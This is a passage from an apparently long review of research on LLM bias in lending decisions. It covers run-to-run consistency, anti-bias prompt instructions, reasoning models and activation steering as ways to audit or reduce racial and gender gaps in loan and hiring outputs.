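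*When Stability Fails* (2026) found that some models asked to shortlist genes gave nearly the same list each time they saw the same prompt, but a very different list after a small change in wording. Repeating one prompt many times would not have exposed this sensitivity.

A temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers either. Computers round the long sums inside a model, and the rounding can depend on what else the machine is processing. When two options are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model selects. Providers may also change their systems without telling customers. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) therefore advises researchers not to treat a temperature of zero as a guarantee, even for models they run themselves.

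Han measured how often repeated runs departed from a model's most common answer to the same case:

| Model | Cases | Randomness | Runs that departed from the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, run locally | Invented | Temperature zero | 0 of 320 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hosted | Invented | Temperature zero | 1 of 320 |
| Claude Opus 5, hosted | Invented | Provider's default | 1 of 960 |
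| Llama 3.2 3B, run locally | Invented | Default | 14 of 160 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, run locally | Real credit applications | Default | 22 of 160 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, run locally | Real credit applications | Default | 18 of 160 |

*The counts for default randomness in the Llama models come from the published agreement rates.*

Claude Opus 5 was very consistent, even though customers can no longer set its temperature. The one exception was a loan decision, which changed from a clear approval to a referral that cited a single late payment. Han points out that one case is too few to estimate a rate, but enough to show that an identical file can get a different answer.

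The small Llama models were much less consistent when their randomness was left on. In the invented cases, two runs of Llama 3.1 8B on the same case disagreed 21% of the time. Several of the audits described earlier used this model. If they had left the randomness on and run each application once, about a fifth of their matched pairs might have received different decisions by chance alone. The average gap would still be roughly right in a large enough sample, but a count of the applicants affected by race would be much too high.

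A model can also easily be consistent for bad reasons. Llama 3.2 3B gave identical answers at a temperature of zero on the real credit applications because it approved every one. A lender that checked only whether decisions were repeatable would have given it a perfect score.

Model outputs vary much more on other financial tasks. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran five models repeatedly at a temperature of zero on tasks such as database queries and questions about documents. Two small models always gave the same output, but GPT-OSS-120B did so only 12.5% of the time. With 16 runs per condition, the plausible range for that figure is 3.5% to 36%. The study compared written outputs rather than loan decisions, and differently worded answers can lead to the same decision.

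Bowen and colleagues reran their GPT-4 Turbo experiment in July at two temperatures, which helps to separate randomness from change over time. Raising the temperature from zero to 0.3 changed the racial approval gap by only 0.6 percentage points, whereas the gap had grown by 5 points since April.

GPT-4 Turbo's treatment of credit scores, as well as race, changed between April and July. A difference of one standard deviation in credit score changed the approval rate by 6.5 percentage points in July, up from 4.3 in April. The code printed in the paper specifies a dated version of the model, so choosing a fixed version may not have been enough to keep its behaviour the same. Bowen and colleagues don't report how many individual applications got a different decision, which a lender would need to know before telling an applicant that the first decision was final.

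### Reasoning before answering

Most of the mortgage audits required the model to answer immediately. Many current models can write out their reasoning first, which might help them weigh the finances properly and ignore irrelevant details. But it might also give them more opportunities to reason their way to a biased decision.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* tested models that reasoned before deciding on loans. One experiment added a sentence about the applicant's religion to 2,500 invented applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, only 12.4% of the responses gave religion as a reason.

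In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one version and as a weakness outweighed by good credit in the other. Either explanation would look reasonable to a reviewer who saw only one of them. The experiment shows that reasoning doesn't reliably remove such effects, but not whether it makes them larger or smaller, because it didn't include the same model without reasoning.

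Research outside lending has had mixed results. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested models from four families on 30 short decision problems designed to trigger six well-known human biases, including the framing effect, where people choose differently depending on how the same options are described. The study allowed up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning and collected 12,350 answers. The reasoning model was not less biased than its non-reasoning counterpart in any family, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias in any model.

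*BiasTrace* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B gave fewer biased answers to questions about social stereotypes at medium reasoning effort than at low effort. Its reasoning averaged only 86 tokens at medium effort and 24 at low effort, so the result may reflect the difference between brief reasoning and almost none more than the effect of long deliberation. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) reviews earlier studies with conflicting results and itself concludes that reasoning resolves some biases but creates more.

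These results don't justify assuming that a reasoning model will be a fairer underwriter, and they leave open whether it would be a more consistent one. Han switched off extended reasoning in the repeat-run tests of the Claude models, so the near-perfect agreement there applies only to direct answers. A long chain of reasoning contains many more random choices, any of which could lead the model to reason differently about two identical applications, although a capable model might still reach the same decision on both. Running the same mortgage applications several times with reasoning on and off would answer both questions.

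## Whether telling the model to be fair works

If rewording a prompt can change who gets a loan, a lender might try to make the decisions fair by adding an anti-bias instruction, a sentence that tells the model to be fair, ignore group membership or obey lending law. This is easy to do, even with a model the lender cannot retrain. Two mortgage audits tested such instructions and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Bowen and colleagues found that one sentence removed most of the racial gap, while Agarwal and colleagues found that similar sentences often widened the neighbourhood gap.

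### One sentence for GPT-4 Turbo

Bowen and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo their 6,000 prompts again, this time with the words "You should use no bias in making this decision" before both the approval question and the interest rate question. The line stating the applicant's race stayed in the prompt. They then fitted one regression to all 12,000 answers:

y_im = β_CS × CreditScore_im + β_B × Black_im + β_M × Mitigation_im + β_MCS × (Mitigation_im × CreditScore_im) + β_MB × (Mitigation_im × Black_im) + φ_i + u_im

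The variable Mitigation is 1 if the prompt contains the instruction and 0 if it doesn't, so the racial gap is β_B without the instruction and β_B + β_MB with it. With the instruction, the approval gap is −8.5 + 8.6 = 0.1 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.83). The interest rate gap is 35.2 − 21.4 = 13.8 basis points, about 60% smaller than without the instruction.

They also tried a legal wording, telling the model to comply with "the Fair Lending Act and ECOA", although no federal statute is called the Fair Lending Act. This wording worked less well. They had thought that mentioning the law might raise the stakes, or that the wording might be less effective because it included little about the decision itself.

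| | No instruction | "Use no bias" | Legal wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gap (percentage points) | 8.5 | 0 | about 2.5 |
| Rate gap (basis points) | 35 | 14 | about 25 |
| Rate gap at a credit score of 640 | 49 | 18 | |
| Rate gap at a credit score of 790 | 21 | 10 | |

*The figures for the legal wording come from the published reductions of about 70% and 30%. The last two rows come from putting the credit scores into the fitted equations.*

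The gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants disappeared at every credit score. White applicants' approval rate did not change significantly, so the gap must have closed because the model approved more Black applicants.

The instruction also lowered the average rate across the sample by 21 basis points, with white applicants' rates falling by 10.7 and Black applicants' by about 32. On the $320,000 loan described earlier, the lender would receive about $45 a month less. Credit scores also had less effect on rates. The difference between white applicants with scores of 640 and 790 shrank from about 155 basis points to about 143. These changes may be harmless, but a lender that added the instruction to fix a legal problem would also change its prices.

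The remaining gap of 14 basis points would cost a Black borrower about $30 a month on the same loan. Bowen and colleagues found a smaller gap, 10 basis points, when they replaced the race line with a name and gave no instruction. For pricing, then, removing the race line reduced the gap more than telling the model to be unbiased.

Bowen and colleagues use the experiment to illustrate a routine for managing risk, in which a lender tests the model, finds a disparity and fixes it. They don't claim that their fairness instruction is the best one, and they tested it on only one model and only with applications that stated the applicant's race. The same model's approval gap grew by 5 points in three months under an unchanged prompt, so a lender would have to keep repeating the test.

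### Three instructions for four small models

Agarwal and colleagues put their instructions in the system message, the part of a prompt that sets general rules for the model. They ran all 8,373 pairs of applications with each of three instructions, which said roughly this:

- **Legal:** Make fair and unbiased decisions that comply with ECOA, and do not discriminate by race, colour, national origin or any other protected characteristic.
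- **Explicit:** Use only the financial characteristics of the application. The neighbourhood's demographic makeup, its minority share and other characteristics of the tract "must not influence your decision or reason codes".
- **Examiner:** You are a fair lending compliance examiner, and any decision influenced by neighbourhood demographics would be illegal proxy discrimination.

| Instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
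|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Legal | 10.3 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Explicit | 5.6 | 8.2 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

*Average gap in denial rates across 15 groups, in percentage points. Positive gaps mean more denials in minority tracts.*

In seven of the twelve combinations of model and instruction, the gap was larger than with no instruction. Some of the changes are too small to mean much, and the paper doesn't test whether they are significant. If two decisions in the smallest group, which has 44 pairs, had gone the other way, a model's average would have moved by 0.3 points, as much as Qwen improved with the examiner instruction. Llama's fall from 12.0 to 5.6 and Qwen's rise from 4.1 to 6.8 are much harder to dismiss.

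The explicit instruction worked best, and it is also the easiest to judge because the two versions of each application differ only in the tract's minority share and relative income. The instruction forbids using either, so a model that followed it perfectly would give both versions the same answer and have a gap of zero. Mistral came close to zero, but its gap was tiny to begin with. Llama still had a gap of 5.6 points, and Llama-Open-Finance's gap barely changed.

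Agarwal and colleagues suggest that more explicit instructions may draw a model's attention to demographics without preventing it from using them. That could explain the examiner results, but it fits poorly with the results for the explicit instruction, which reduced the gap in three of the four models even though it lists the demographic details one by one.

The examiner instruction gave the model two roles, because the rest of the prompt still called it a mortgage underwriting assistant. Examiners look for faults, so the model may have become stricter with every applicant. That could have moved more applications close to the threshold, where the neighbourhood can change the decision.

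Readers can't check this because the paper gives denial rates only for the prompt without an instruction. The missing rates also make Llama's improvement harder to interpret. A gap in percentage points shrinks when a model stops using the neighbourhood, but also when it starts approving or denying nearly everyone. Bowen and colleagues reported what happened to white applicants, so their result doesn't have this ambiguity.

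### The reasons became vaguer

The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave for denials. Regulation B requires specific reasons, so Agarwal and colleagues were particularly concerned about the code "Other".

| Model | No instruction | Legal | Explicit | Examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 11 | 13 | 6 | 7 |
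| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 15 | 9 | 14 |
| All four models | 20 | 35 | 15 | 29 |

*Number of groups, out of 15 for each model, in which the model cited "Other" significantly more often for minority tracts.*

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that anti-bias prompting increases this disparity. It did with the legal and examiner instructions, but with the explicit one the total fell from 20 to 15. The number of groups in which minority tracts received significantly more reasons also fell, from 47 of 60 to 23. These counts have the same weakness as the denial gaps. They cover only applications that a model denied in both tracts, so if an instruction led to fewer such denials, some differences could have lost statistical significance without getting smaller.

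Qwen's response to the legal instruction is the most worrying. It gave an average of 4.39 reasons for denial in Black tracts in Illinois, compared with 5.21 in the matching white tracts. A lender that only counted reasons might mistake this for an improvement, because without an instruction Qwen had tended to give minority tracts more reasons. Qwen cited "Other" in 68.1% of denials for Black tracts and 41.7% of those for white tracts, and it cited nearly every specific reason less often for minority tracts. Applicants in minority tracts were therefore more likely to get a reason they could not fix or dispute.

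The explicit instruction to be fair led Llama to replace one unsupported reason with another. Without the instruction, Llama cited collateral more often for minority tracts in 13 groups and showed no difference in how often it cited credit history. With the instruction, the collateral difference disappeared in all 13, but Llama cited credit history more often for minority tracts in 10. In Illinois, it cited credit history 56.8% of the time for Asian tracts and 44.3% for the comparison tracts. The new reason is arguably worse because it faults the applicant rather than the house.

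### Instructions in hiring

Anti-bias instructions gained their good reputation from studies outside mortgage lending. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, the 2023 Anthropic audit mentioned earlier, the gaps shrank greatly when the model was told that it was really important for race, gender and age not to influence the decision. Another group got a similar result in 2023 with real résumés.

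Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether telling a model to be fair still works when the prompt is more realistic. They used 111 real résumés for information technology jobs, with names and pronouns that signalled race and sex, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a one-line reminder about discrimination law to a three-paragraph statement of principles. One was a stronger version of the Anthropic sentence that also told the model not to favour historically disadvantaged groups.

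Karvonen and Marks tested four open-weight models with a simple prompt, and the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points in all of them. They then added a real company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

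All these gaps favoured Black candidates. The models also favoured women, usually by a smaller margin. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the references to diversity in Meta's text caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size when those references were deleted. Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the racial gap, but it returned when Karvonen and Marks also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

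Part of this increase may come from measuring the gap in percentage points, because Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple setting and only 40% in the realistic one. If a candidate's race changed the odds of an interview by the same proportion in both settings, a 2-point gap at 87% would become a gap of about 4 points at 40%. That leaves most of the 11 points unexplained.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with no instruction. The four instructions did not prevent the gaps, but the gaps might have been larger without them, or the instructions might have helped cause them. One instruction was to check whether a missing requirement was an arbitrary filter that could exclude protected groups, which could easily lead a model to be lenient with some candidates. The results varied between the instructions, with gaps of up to 15 points for some combinations of model, company and wording.

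*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models on hiring decisions with and without an instruction to be fair. The researchers gave the models 120 résumés under male, female and gender-neutral names, with pronouns after the neutral ones, and asked how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay. Without the instruction, the models generally preferred to hire women but offered them less money. The researchers then added a sentence about upholding the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly, asked the models for their reasons, or did both. None of these changes consistently reduced the differences.

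In one case, the diversity sentence seems to have created a difference. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference in hiring between candidates with different pronouns (p = 0.26) until the sentence was added (p < 10⁻⁸⁶). Asking models for reasons made them 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone, depending on the names and the rest of the prompt.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Gerszberg and colleagues also measure bias as one minus the p-value, which reflects how confident a researcher can be that a difference exists rather than how large it is. A sentence about diversity and inclusion is not quite a request to ignore gender, and some models may have treated it as a request to hire more women.

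### Why one audit succeeded and the other failed

The most popular explanation would probably be that a model can easily ignore a line labelled "Race" but has more trouble identifying, and so ignoring, a proxy. This may be true of names, but it explains the neighbourhood audit less well, because the minority share there was also a labelled line and the explicit instruction named it. If a label were enough, that instruction should have worked about as well as Bowen and colleagues' sentence did.

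Model size is a more plausible explanation for the different results. GPT-4 Turbo was a leading model of its time, while the four models in the neighbourhood audit are small, and larger models usually follow instructions better. But the large commercial models in Karvonen and Marks' experiment also developed gaps despite their instructions, so size doesn't guarantee that instructions will work.

The position of the instruction also differed. Bowen and colleagues put theirs directly before each question, so the model received it twice. Agarwal and colleagues put theirs in the system message, before the list of denial codes and the application. In the hiring prompts, the instruction came before the job description, so adding a long text about Meta's culture also moved the instruction further from the answer. That distance could explain some of the apparent effect of realism.

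The unfamiliar chat format makes this worse for the neighbourhood audit. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the format can change how strongly a model responds to the system message, which contained the instructions. A model that treated those instructions as ordinary text might have followed them less closely.

The two audits also worded their instructions differently. Agarwal and colleagues' legal instruction resembles the legal wording that Bowen and colleagues tried, which was the weaker of their two. Comparing Agarwal and colleagues' legal instruction with Bowen and colleagues' more successful "use no bias" exaggerates the disagreement. It is fairer to compare "use no bias" with Agarwal and colleagues' explicit instruction, because each was the best in its own audit, and both did at least some good.

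Size and position probably matter most, but no published result rules out the others.

### Does an instruction only hide the bias?

Cook and Kazinnik object to the whole approach of telling a model to be fair, arguing that racial bias is deeply embedded in these models and that an instruction may mask it without removing it. They compare "use no bias" to asking a supplier for products labelled "defect-free" without inspecting how the supplier makes them. They base their argument on measurements showing that the models' internal activations respond to race, and they prefer to change those activations directly. They don't report testing a fairness instruction.

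One could reply that a lender needs correct decisions, whatever happens inside the model, and that an applicant who gets the right loan at the right price isn't harmed by the model's internal activations. Cook and Kazinnik's definition supports this reply, since they call a model socially unbiased if it gives identical responses to identical financial details, regardless of group. If an instruction achieved that for every application, the bias would be gone by their definition.

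The supplier comparison is also a little unfair to Bowen and colleagues, because they checked 6,000 of the model's outputs to see whether the instruction to be fair had worked. Checking the outputs reduces the need to examine how the model produced them.

A lender can't test the instruction on every application. It can test only a sample, and must assume that the instruction will work equally well on other files, products and prompts. Karvonen and Marks' results are a good reason to doubt this. With the same instructions, the gap was almost zero under one prompt and 11 points under another. If the model still represents race and could use it, a change elsewhere in the prompt may bring the disparity back. Put this way, the masking argument is a prediction about the model's behavior on new inputs, which a lender can test.

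When given the legal instruction, Qwen explained its denials in minority tracts more briefly and vaguely, while its gap in denials grew. An instruction like that is harmful because it makes the discrimination harder for the applicant to detect.

### How to separate the explanations

The existing audits differ in too many ways to tell which one affected the results. A better experiment would vary the possible causes independently on the same set of applications. Researchers could start with 1,000 of the HMDA applications and two sizes of the same model, such as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

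| Possible cause | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Proxies are harder to ignore | A race line, the tract's minority share or a name | The instruction removes a larger share of the gap for the race line |
| Small models follow instructions badly | 8B or 70B | It removes a larger share in the 70B model |
| The instruction is too far from the question | System message or directly before the question | It removes a larger share next to the question |
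| The chat format weakens the instruction | The audit's format or the model's own | It removes a larger share in the model's own format |

Each prompt would either have no extra sentence or include one of three: "use no bias", an explicit instruction naming the detail to ignore, or a neutral sentence such as "Please read the application carefully". The neutral sentence is a control, because almost any change of wording can change a small model's decisions. If it reduced the gap as much as "use no bias" did, the reduction would not be evidence that asking for fairness works.

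Each version of an application needs seven prompts: one for each of the three sentences in each of two positions, and one without any of them. With two versions, three signals, two formats and two model sizes, the total is 168,000 prompts, fewer than the 267,936 that Agarwal and colleagues ran. The researchers should publish the denial rates for both groups in every condition. They should also ask the model for an interest rate, because GPT-4 Turbo's gap in interest rates remained after the instruction.

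Neither mortgage audit tested whether an instruction to be fair works when applicants' names signal their race. That test would be the most useful to a lender, which can delete a race line or a minority percentage but cannot easily remove every name.

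## What tests inside the model add

An audit of a model's outputs can test only the prompts its auditors thought to write. With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine the numbers the model computes between reading an application and answering, and change them to see whether the decision changes. Tripathy and Buckmann did this with Gemma 3 12B, which had approved applicants with Black- and white-associated names at nearly the same rate. The two sets of names still produced different numbers inside the model, and increasing that difference turned approvals into denials. It is much less clear that the difference puts borrowers at risk.

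### Layers, activations and the difference vector

An LLM processes a prompt in a series of steps called layers. Gemma 3 12B has 48 of them. After each layer, every token in the prompt has a list of several thousand numbers, called its activations. The next layer adjusts the list, and after the last layer the model calculates its logits from the final token's list. Tripathy and Buckmann compare the final token's activations, which combine information from the whole application.

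For each pair of applications, they subtract the activations for the white-associated name from those for the Black-associated name. The average over all N pairs is the difference vector for layer l:

μ_l = (1/N) × Σ_i (h_il,Black − h_il,white)

where h_il is the list of activations for pair i at that layer. Averaging removes much of what is peculiar to one name and keeps what separates the two groups of names.

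Steering means adding such a vector back while the model is running:

h̃_l = h_l + d × α × μ_l

Here d is +1 to move an application towards the Black-associated names and −1 to move it towards the white-associated names, and α sets the strength of the move.

Suppose the list had only two numbers, (10, 4) for an applicant called Emily, and the difference vector was (0.2, 0). Changing her name to a typical Black-associated one would give about (10.2, 4). Steering with a strength of 40, the highest that Tripathy and Buckmann used, would give (18, 4).

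### Turning approvals into denials

In Gemma, the length of the difference vector grew from nearly 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies a racial signal and then suppresses it just before answering.

Activations in language models generally get larger from layer to layer, which makes the growth in the difference less striking. The difference was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers it grew roughly in proportion to them. Rescaling may also explain part of the final drop. Models like Gemma rescale their activations before calculating the logits, and the software library used here normally reports the last layer after that rescaling.

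The steering tests used 100 pairs of applications. Gemma had approved 32 of the versions with white-associated names and 31 of those with Black-associated names.

| Names | Original decision | Steered towards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated | 32 approved | Black-associated names | Almost all became denials |
| Black-associated | 31 approved | White-associated names | Much less effect |
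| White-associated | 68 denied | Black-associated names | Little effect |
| Black-associated | 69 denied | White-associated names | Little effect |

*The strongest result came from steering in layers 18 to 24 with a strength of 40.*

A comparison reported in the paper's introduction is evidence that the content of the vector matters. Gemma denied about two-thirds of this sample, so any disturbance that damaged its judgement might push approvals towards denial. If that fully explained the denials, steering approved applications with Black-associated names towards white-associated ones should also have produced many denials, but it was reportedly much less effective. The results section gives no rate for this comparison and seems to describe it as a test of denied applications.

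Qwen2.5-14B also had equal approval rates and a growing internal difference, but its asymmetry was the opposite of Gemma's. Steering worked best on applications with Black-associated names, and in later layers than in Gemma. The direction of the asymmetry therefore depends on the model and can't be inferred from equal approval rates.

Steering Llama 3.1 8B did not reliably change its decisions. The researchers allowed only A or B as answers, so the model had to choose one even when it was incoherent. At the layers where steering had an effect, the combined probability of A and B fell below 50%, so without this restriction the model would more often have printed something else.

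Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that Llama may be too small for the method and sensibly don't treat the failure as proof of robustness. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works better when the differences from individual pairs point in similar directions, so a failed test may only mean that the average of those differences represents them poorly. A vector that works on average can still fail on many inputs. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites earlier research in which vectors of this kind moved behaviour the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs.

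### Is the vector about race?

Tripathy and Buckmann ran a placebo test with pairs in which both names came from the same racial group. The difference vector was much smaller, and steering with it changed far fewer decisions. An arbitrary change of name therefore doesn't have the same effect. But a smaller vector also changes the model's activations less at the same α, and they don't report a test with vectors of equal length.

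Vector length also complicates another experiment, in which the researchers took difference vectors from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 turned all 32 approvals into denials at a strength of only 10. They conclude that the late layers carry a real signal that the model has learned not to use. The layer 46 vector can clearly change decisions, but it is longer than layer 24's own vector, so the result doesn't show that it has a stronger effect for its length.

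They also looked for a single internal "race" feature with sparse autoencoders, tools that try to split activations into thousands of features, each ideally matching one recognisable idea. At four layers, they ranked the features by how much each varied with the racial group of the name after accounting for finances and county. None of the features that stood out had a recognisable connection with race.

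The researchers suggest that the information may be spread over many features, or that a tool with about 16,000 features may be too coarse to isolate it. They warn that an audit based on such features could give false reassurance. The vector may also mix race with presumed class, familiarity and whatever else separates the two lists of names, in which case there may be no single feature to find.

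A stricter test would compare the vector with others that disturb the model equally. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) did this for a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. It adjusted 960 alternative vectors so that each changed the model's answers to unrelated prompts by about the same amount.

The real vector had a larger effect than all 320 random directions. However, 4 of the 320 vectors built from the same examples with randomly reversed labels had even larger effects, and the real vector failed the strict threshold that the researchers had set in advance. Those four pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one, so the failure doesn't make the vector meaningless, but it does show that beating random directions is a fairly easy test.

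Disturbing a model's activations can by itself cause rejections. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave the much smaller Gemma 2B invented applications, and it accepted 55% of those for college and 64% of those for jobs. When they deleted a random part of its activations, covering about a quarter of the dimensions at one layer, it rejected every applicant. In another test, with a different prompt format and layer, a random deletion raised acceptances from 41% to 64%. A lender that doesn't test random deletions as a control could easily mistake the effects of damaging the model for hidden prejudice.

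### Using a vector to shrink the gap

Cook and Kazinnik use steering to reduce racial gaps rather than to expose them. They wrote pairs of sentences about loans that differed only in whether the man was Black or white, and recorded how the activations differed at every layer. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the main direction of those differences, which they call a control vector.

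In all five models, Howard and Brigham Young University produced opposite readings along this vector. The models therefore associate the two universities with race, but this doesn't establish that race, rather than religion, caused the gap in interest rates.

To shrink the gap, they added the vector to the activations for one racial group's applications. They tried strengths from −0.2 to 0.2 and kept the one that left the smallest average difference in rates.

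| Model | Race stated, before | Race stated, after | University, before | University, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.4 | 9.5 | 16.2 | 7.0 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 14.0 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Command R | 23.5 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 17.4 |
| Command R+ | 17.6 | 12.0 | 12.2 | 9.8 |

*Average size of the rate difference in basis points, ignoring its direction, with the full financial profile.*

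The average reduction across all prompts, including the short ones, was about 33%, and the largest was about 70%. With the full profile, the reduction averaged 45% when the prompt stated race and 22% when it gave the university. The method therefore worked less well on the less direct signal, the kind a lender is more likely to have on file.

The number of applicants whose rate depended on race usually fell too, but never to zero. In one case, Mistral with the short prompt and the university, it rose from 58 to 72 even though the average difference fell from 29 to 16 basis points.

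Cook and Kazinnik write that the vectors work without impairing the models' overall performance, but they report only the size and frequency of the gaps, not whether the adjusted rates still reflected the risk of each loan. That omission matters because a model that charged every borrower the same rate would have no gap but would be useless for underwriting.

They also appear to have chosen each strength on the same 197 applications for which they report the improvement. Because a strength of zero was one of the options, the average gap on those applications could not have got worse. New applications would give a fairer test. In their appendix, they warn of side effects and advise lenders to audit the outputs after applying a vector.

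The method's legal problem may be greater than its statistical one. It adjusts the model for only one racial group, so a lender would need to know each applicant's race and run a modified model for some of them, which looks very much like disparate treatment. For Llama 3.1 70B, the version that worked best made the adjustment for white applicants, presumably raising their rates. That would narrow the gap without lowering the rate for any Black borrower.

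Nguyen and Tan avoided this problem by identifying the part of Gemma 2B's activations that represented race and replacing it, for every applicant, with the average across racial groups. Their measure of bias fell by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring, while overall acceptance rates rose by only 5 and 2 percentage points. But when they changed the admissions prompt from sentences to a bulleted list, the same kind of intervention cut acceptances from 41% to 4%. A lender would have to repeat the work whenever it changed the prompt.

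### Steering within the model's normal range

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) uses much gentler steering and compares it directly with output tests. In a white-box audit, the auditor can see and change the model's internal numbers. The paper's credit-scoring task concerns gender, not race. The model predicts whether each of 1,000 applicants from a South German dataset is a good or bad credit risk.

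In the output test, the prompt states that the applicant is male or female. In the internal test, the prompt gives the gender as unknown, and the researchers change the activations instead:

h′ = h − ρ × v̂ + λ × v

The vector v represents gender, and v̂ is v scaled to length one. ρ measures how far the application already leans in that direction, so subtracting ρ × v̂ first moves the application to a neutral point. The strength λ then runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). Cyberey and colleagues scale v so that this range matches the strength of the model's gender signals on a separate set of ordinary sentences. Their bias score is the slope of a line fitted to λ and the predicted probability of bad credit.

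| Model | Output test, gender stated | Steering | Output test, strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −5.1 | −4.3 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.1 | −3.7 | −1.8 |

*Percentage points. Negative figures mean that the model was less likely to rate women as bad risks. The paper gives Qwen's first figure as −1.8 in another place.*

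The two methods disagree most for Llama, where the output test found almost nothing, and for Fin-Llama3, a finance model, where their results go in opposite directions. The scores aren't on quite the same scale, because the steering score is the change for one unit of λ and the range from masculine to feminine covers two units. The disagreement for Llama is therefore, if anything, larger than it looks.

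To check which method was right, Cyberey and colleagues ran another output test with first names in place of the stated gender. When they used names given only to girls or only to boys, the results moved close to the steering score for Llama and changed direction for Fin-Llama3. This is the best evidence here that an internal test can detect something a standard output test misses, because ordinary prompts then produced a similar gap.

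However, this result depends on rather extreme names. When the researchers included names that were at least 90% male or female, Llama's gap shrank from 4.3 to 1.3 points. Names used for only one sex are probably rarer than other names, and a model might also react to their rarity.

Gentle steering also seems to have few side effects. The researchers measured how much of the variation in predictions came from each financial detail, such as credit history. Steering changed those shares by no more than 0.01, while adding names to the prompt changed them by up to 0.07. They also found little bias with either method in admissions and medical tasks, so steering doesn't make every task look biased.

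### From "can matter" to "is a risk"

The largest effect on Gemma came from adding 40 times the average difference in activations between Black- and white-associated names. That difference is about 1% of the activations' normal size, so the addition was about 40%. The smallest addition Tripathy and Buckmann tried was still five times the average difference. Changing the name itself, which is roughly equivalent to adding the average difference once, altered only 22 of their 1,500 decisions.

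The sample of 32 approvals is a smaller problem, because nearly all of them changed, which is unlikely to happen by chance. But all 32 came from one model, one prompt and a short list of names, so the rate may not hold for other applications.

A more general objection is that no applicant could cause such a state. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering. The possible prompts correspond to separate points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector almost always moves the activations to somewhere between those points. Mishra and colleagues therefore caution against treating successful steering as evidence that a prompt could produce the same behaviour.

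The proof, though, concerns prompts that exactly reproduce a steered internal state, so it applies to weak steering as well as strong. A prompt might produce a different internal state and still lead to the same denial. Mishra and colleagues searched for matching prompts in three models and found none that came close. But the names test for Llama shows that steering can sometimes point to a gap that ordinary prompts also produce.

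The stored information may also be harmless. A model needs different activations for "Lakisha" and "Emily" to address each applicant by name. A loan officer doesn't discriminate just by recognising that a name is common among Black Americans. Some knowledge of race may even be useful. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) argues that suppressing sensitive concepts can make a model worse at detecting bias.

Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge much of this. They say demographic information may support legitimate personalisation or other tasks, that removing it may make a model less capable, and that they don't know whether instruction tuning created the pattern they found. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports a related pattern in models that interpret images. When a picture left someone's gender unclear, the models often answered "male" even though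 their activations leaned female, and never the reverse. The pattern existed before instruction tuning, which amplified it.

They mainly reply that a lender should not rely on suppression, because changing the prompt or lightly retraining the model can undo its fair outputs. This argument is stronger than the evidence from steering alone, and it fits the earlier concern that an anti-bias instruction may mask a disparity without removing it.

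Internal differences also matter more if a lender uses a hybrid system, in which a conventional scoring model takes an LLM's activations as inputs instead of its written answer. Any suppression of the racial signal in the LLM's final layers would then offer no protection, and the scoring model could learn to use that signal.

Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators could require vendors to show that adding demographic vectors at the layers that matter most does not systematically change decisions. The rule would need to limit the steering strength, since strong enough steering would probably make almost any model fail. The range that Cyberey and colleagues use is a more sensible starting point than 40 times the normal difference.

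## Accuracy against real lenders, loan outcomes and simpler models

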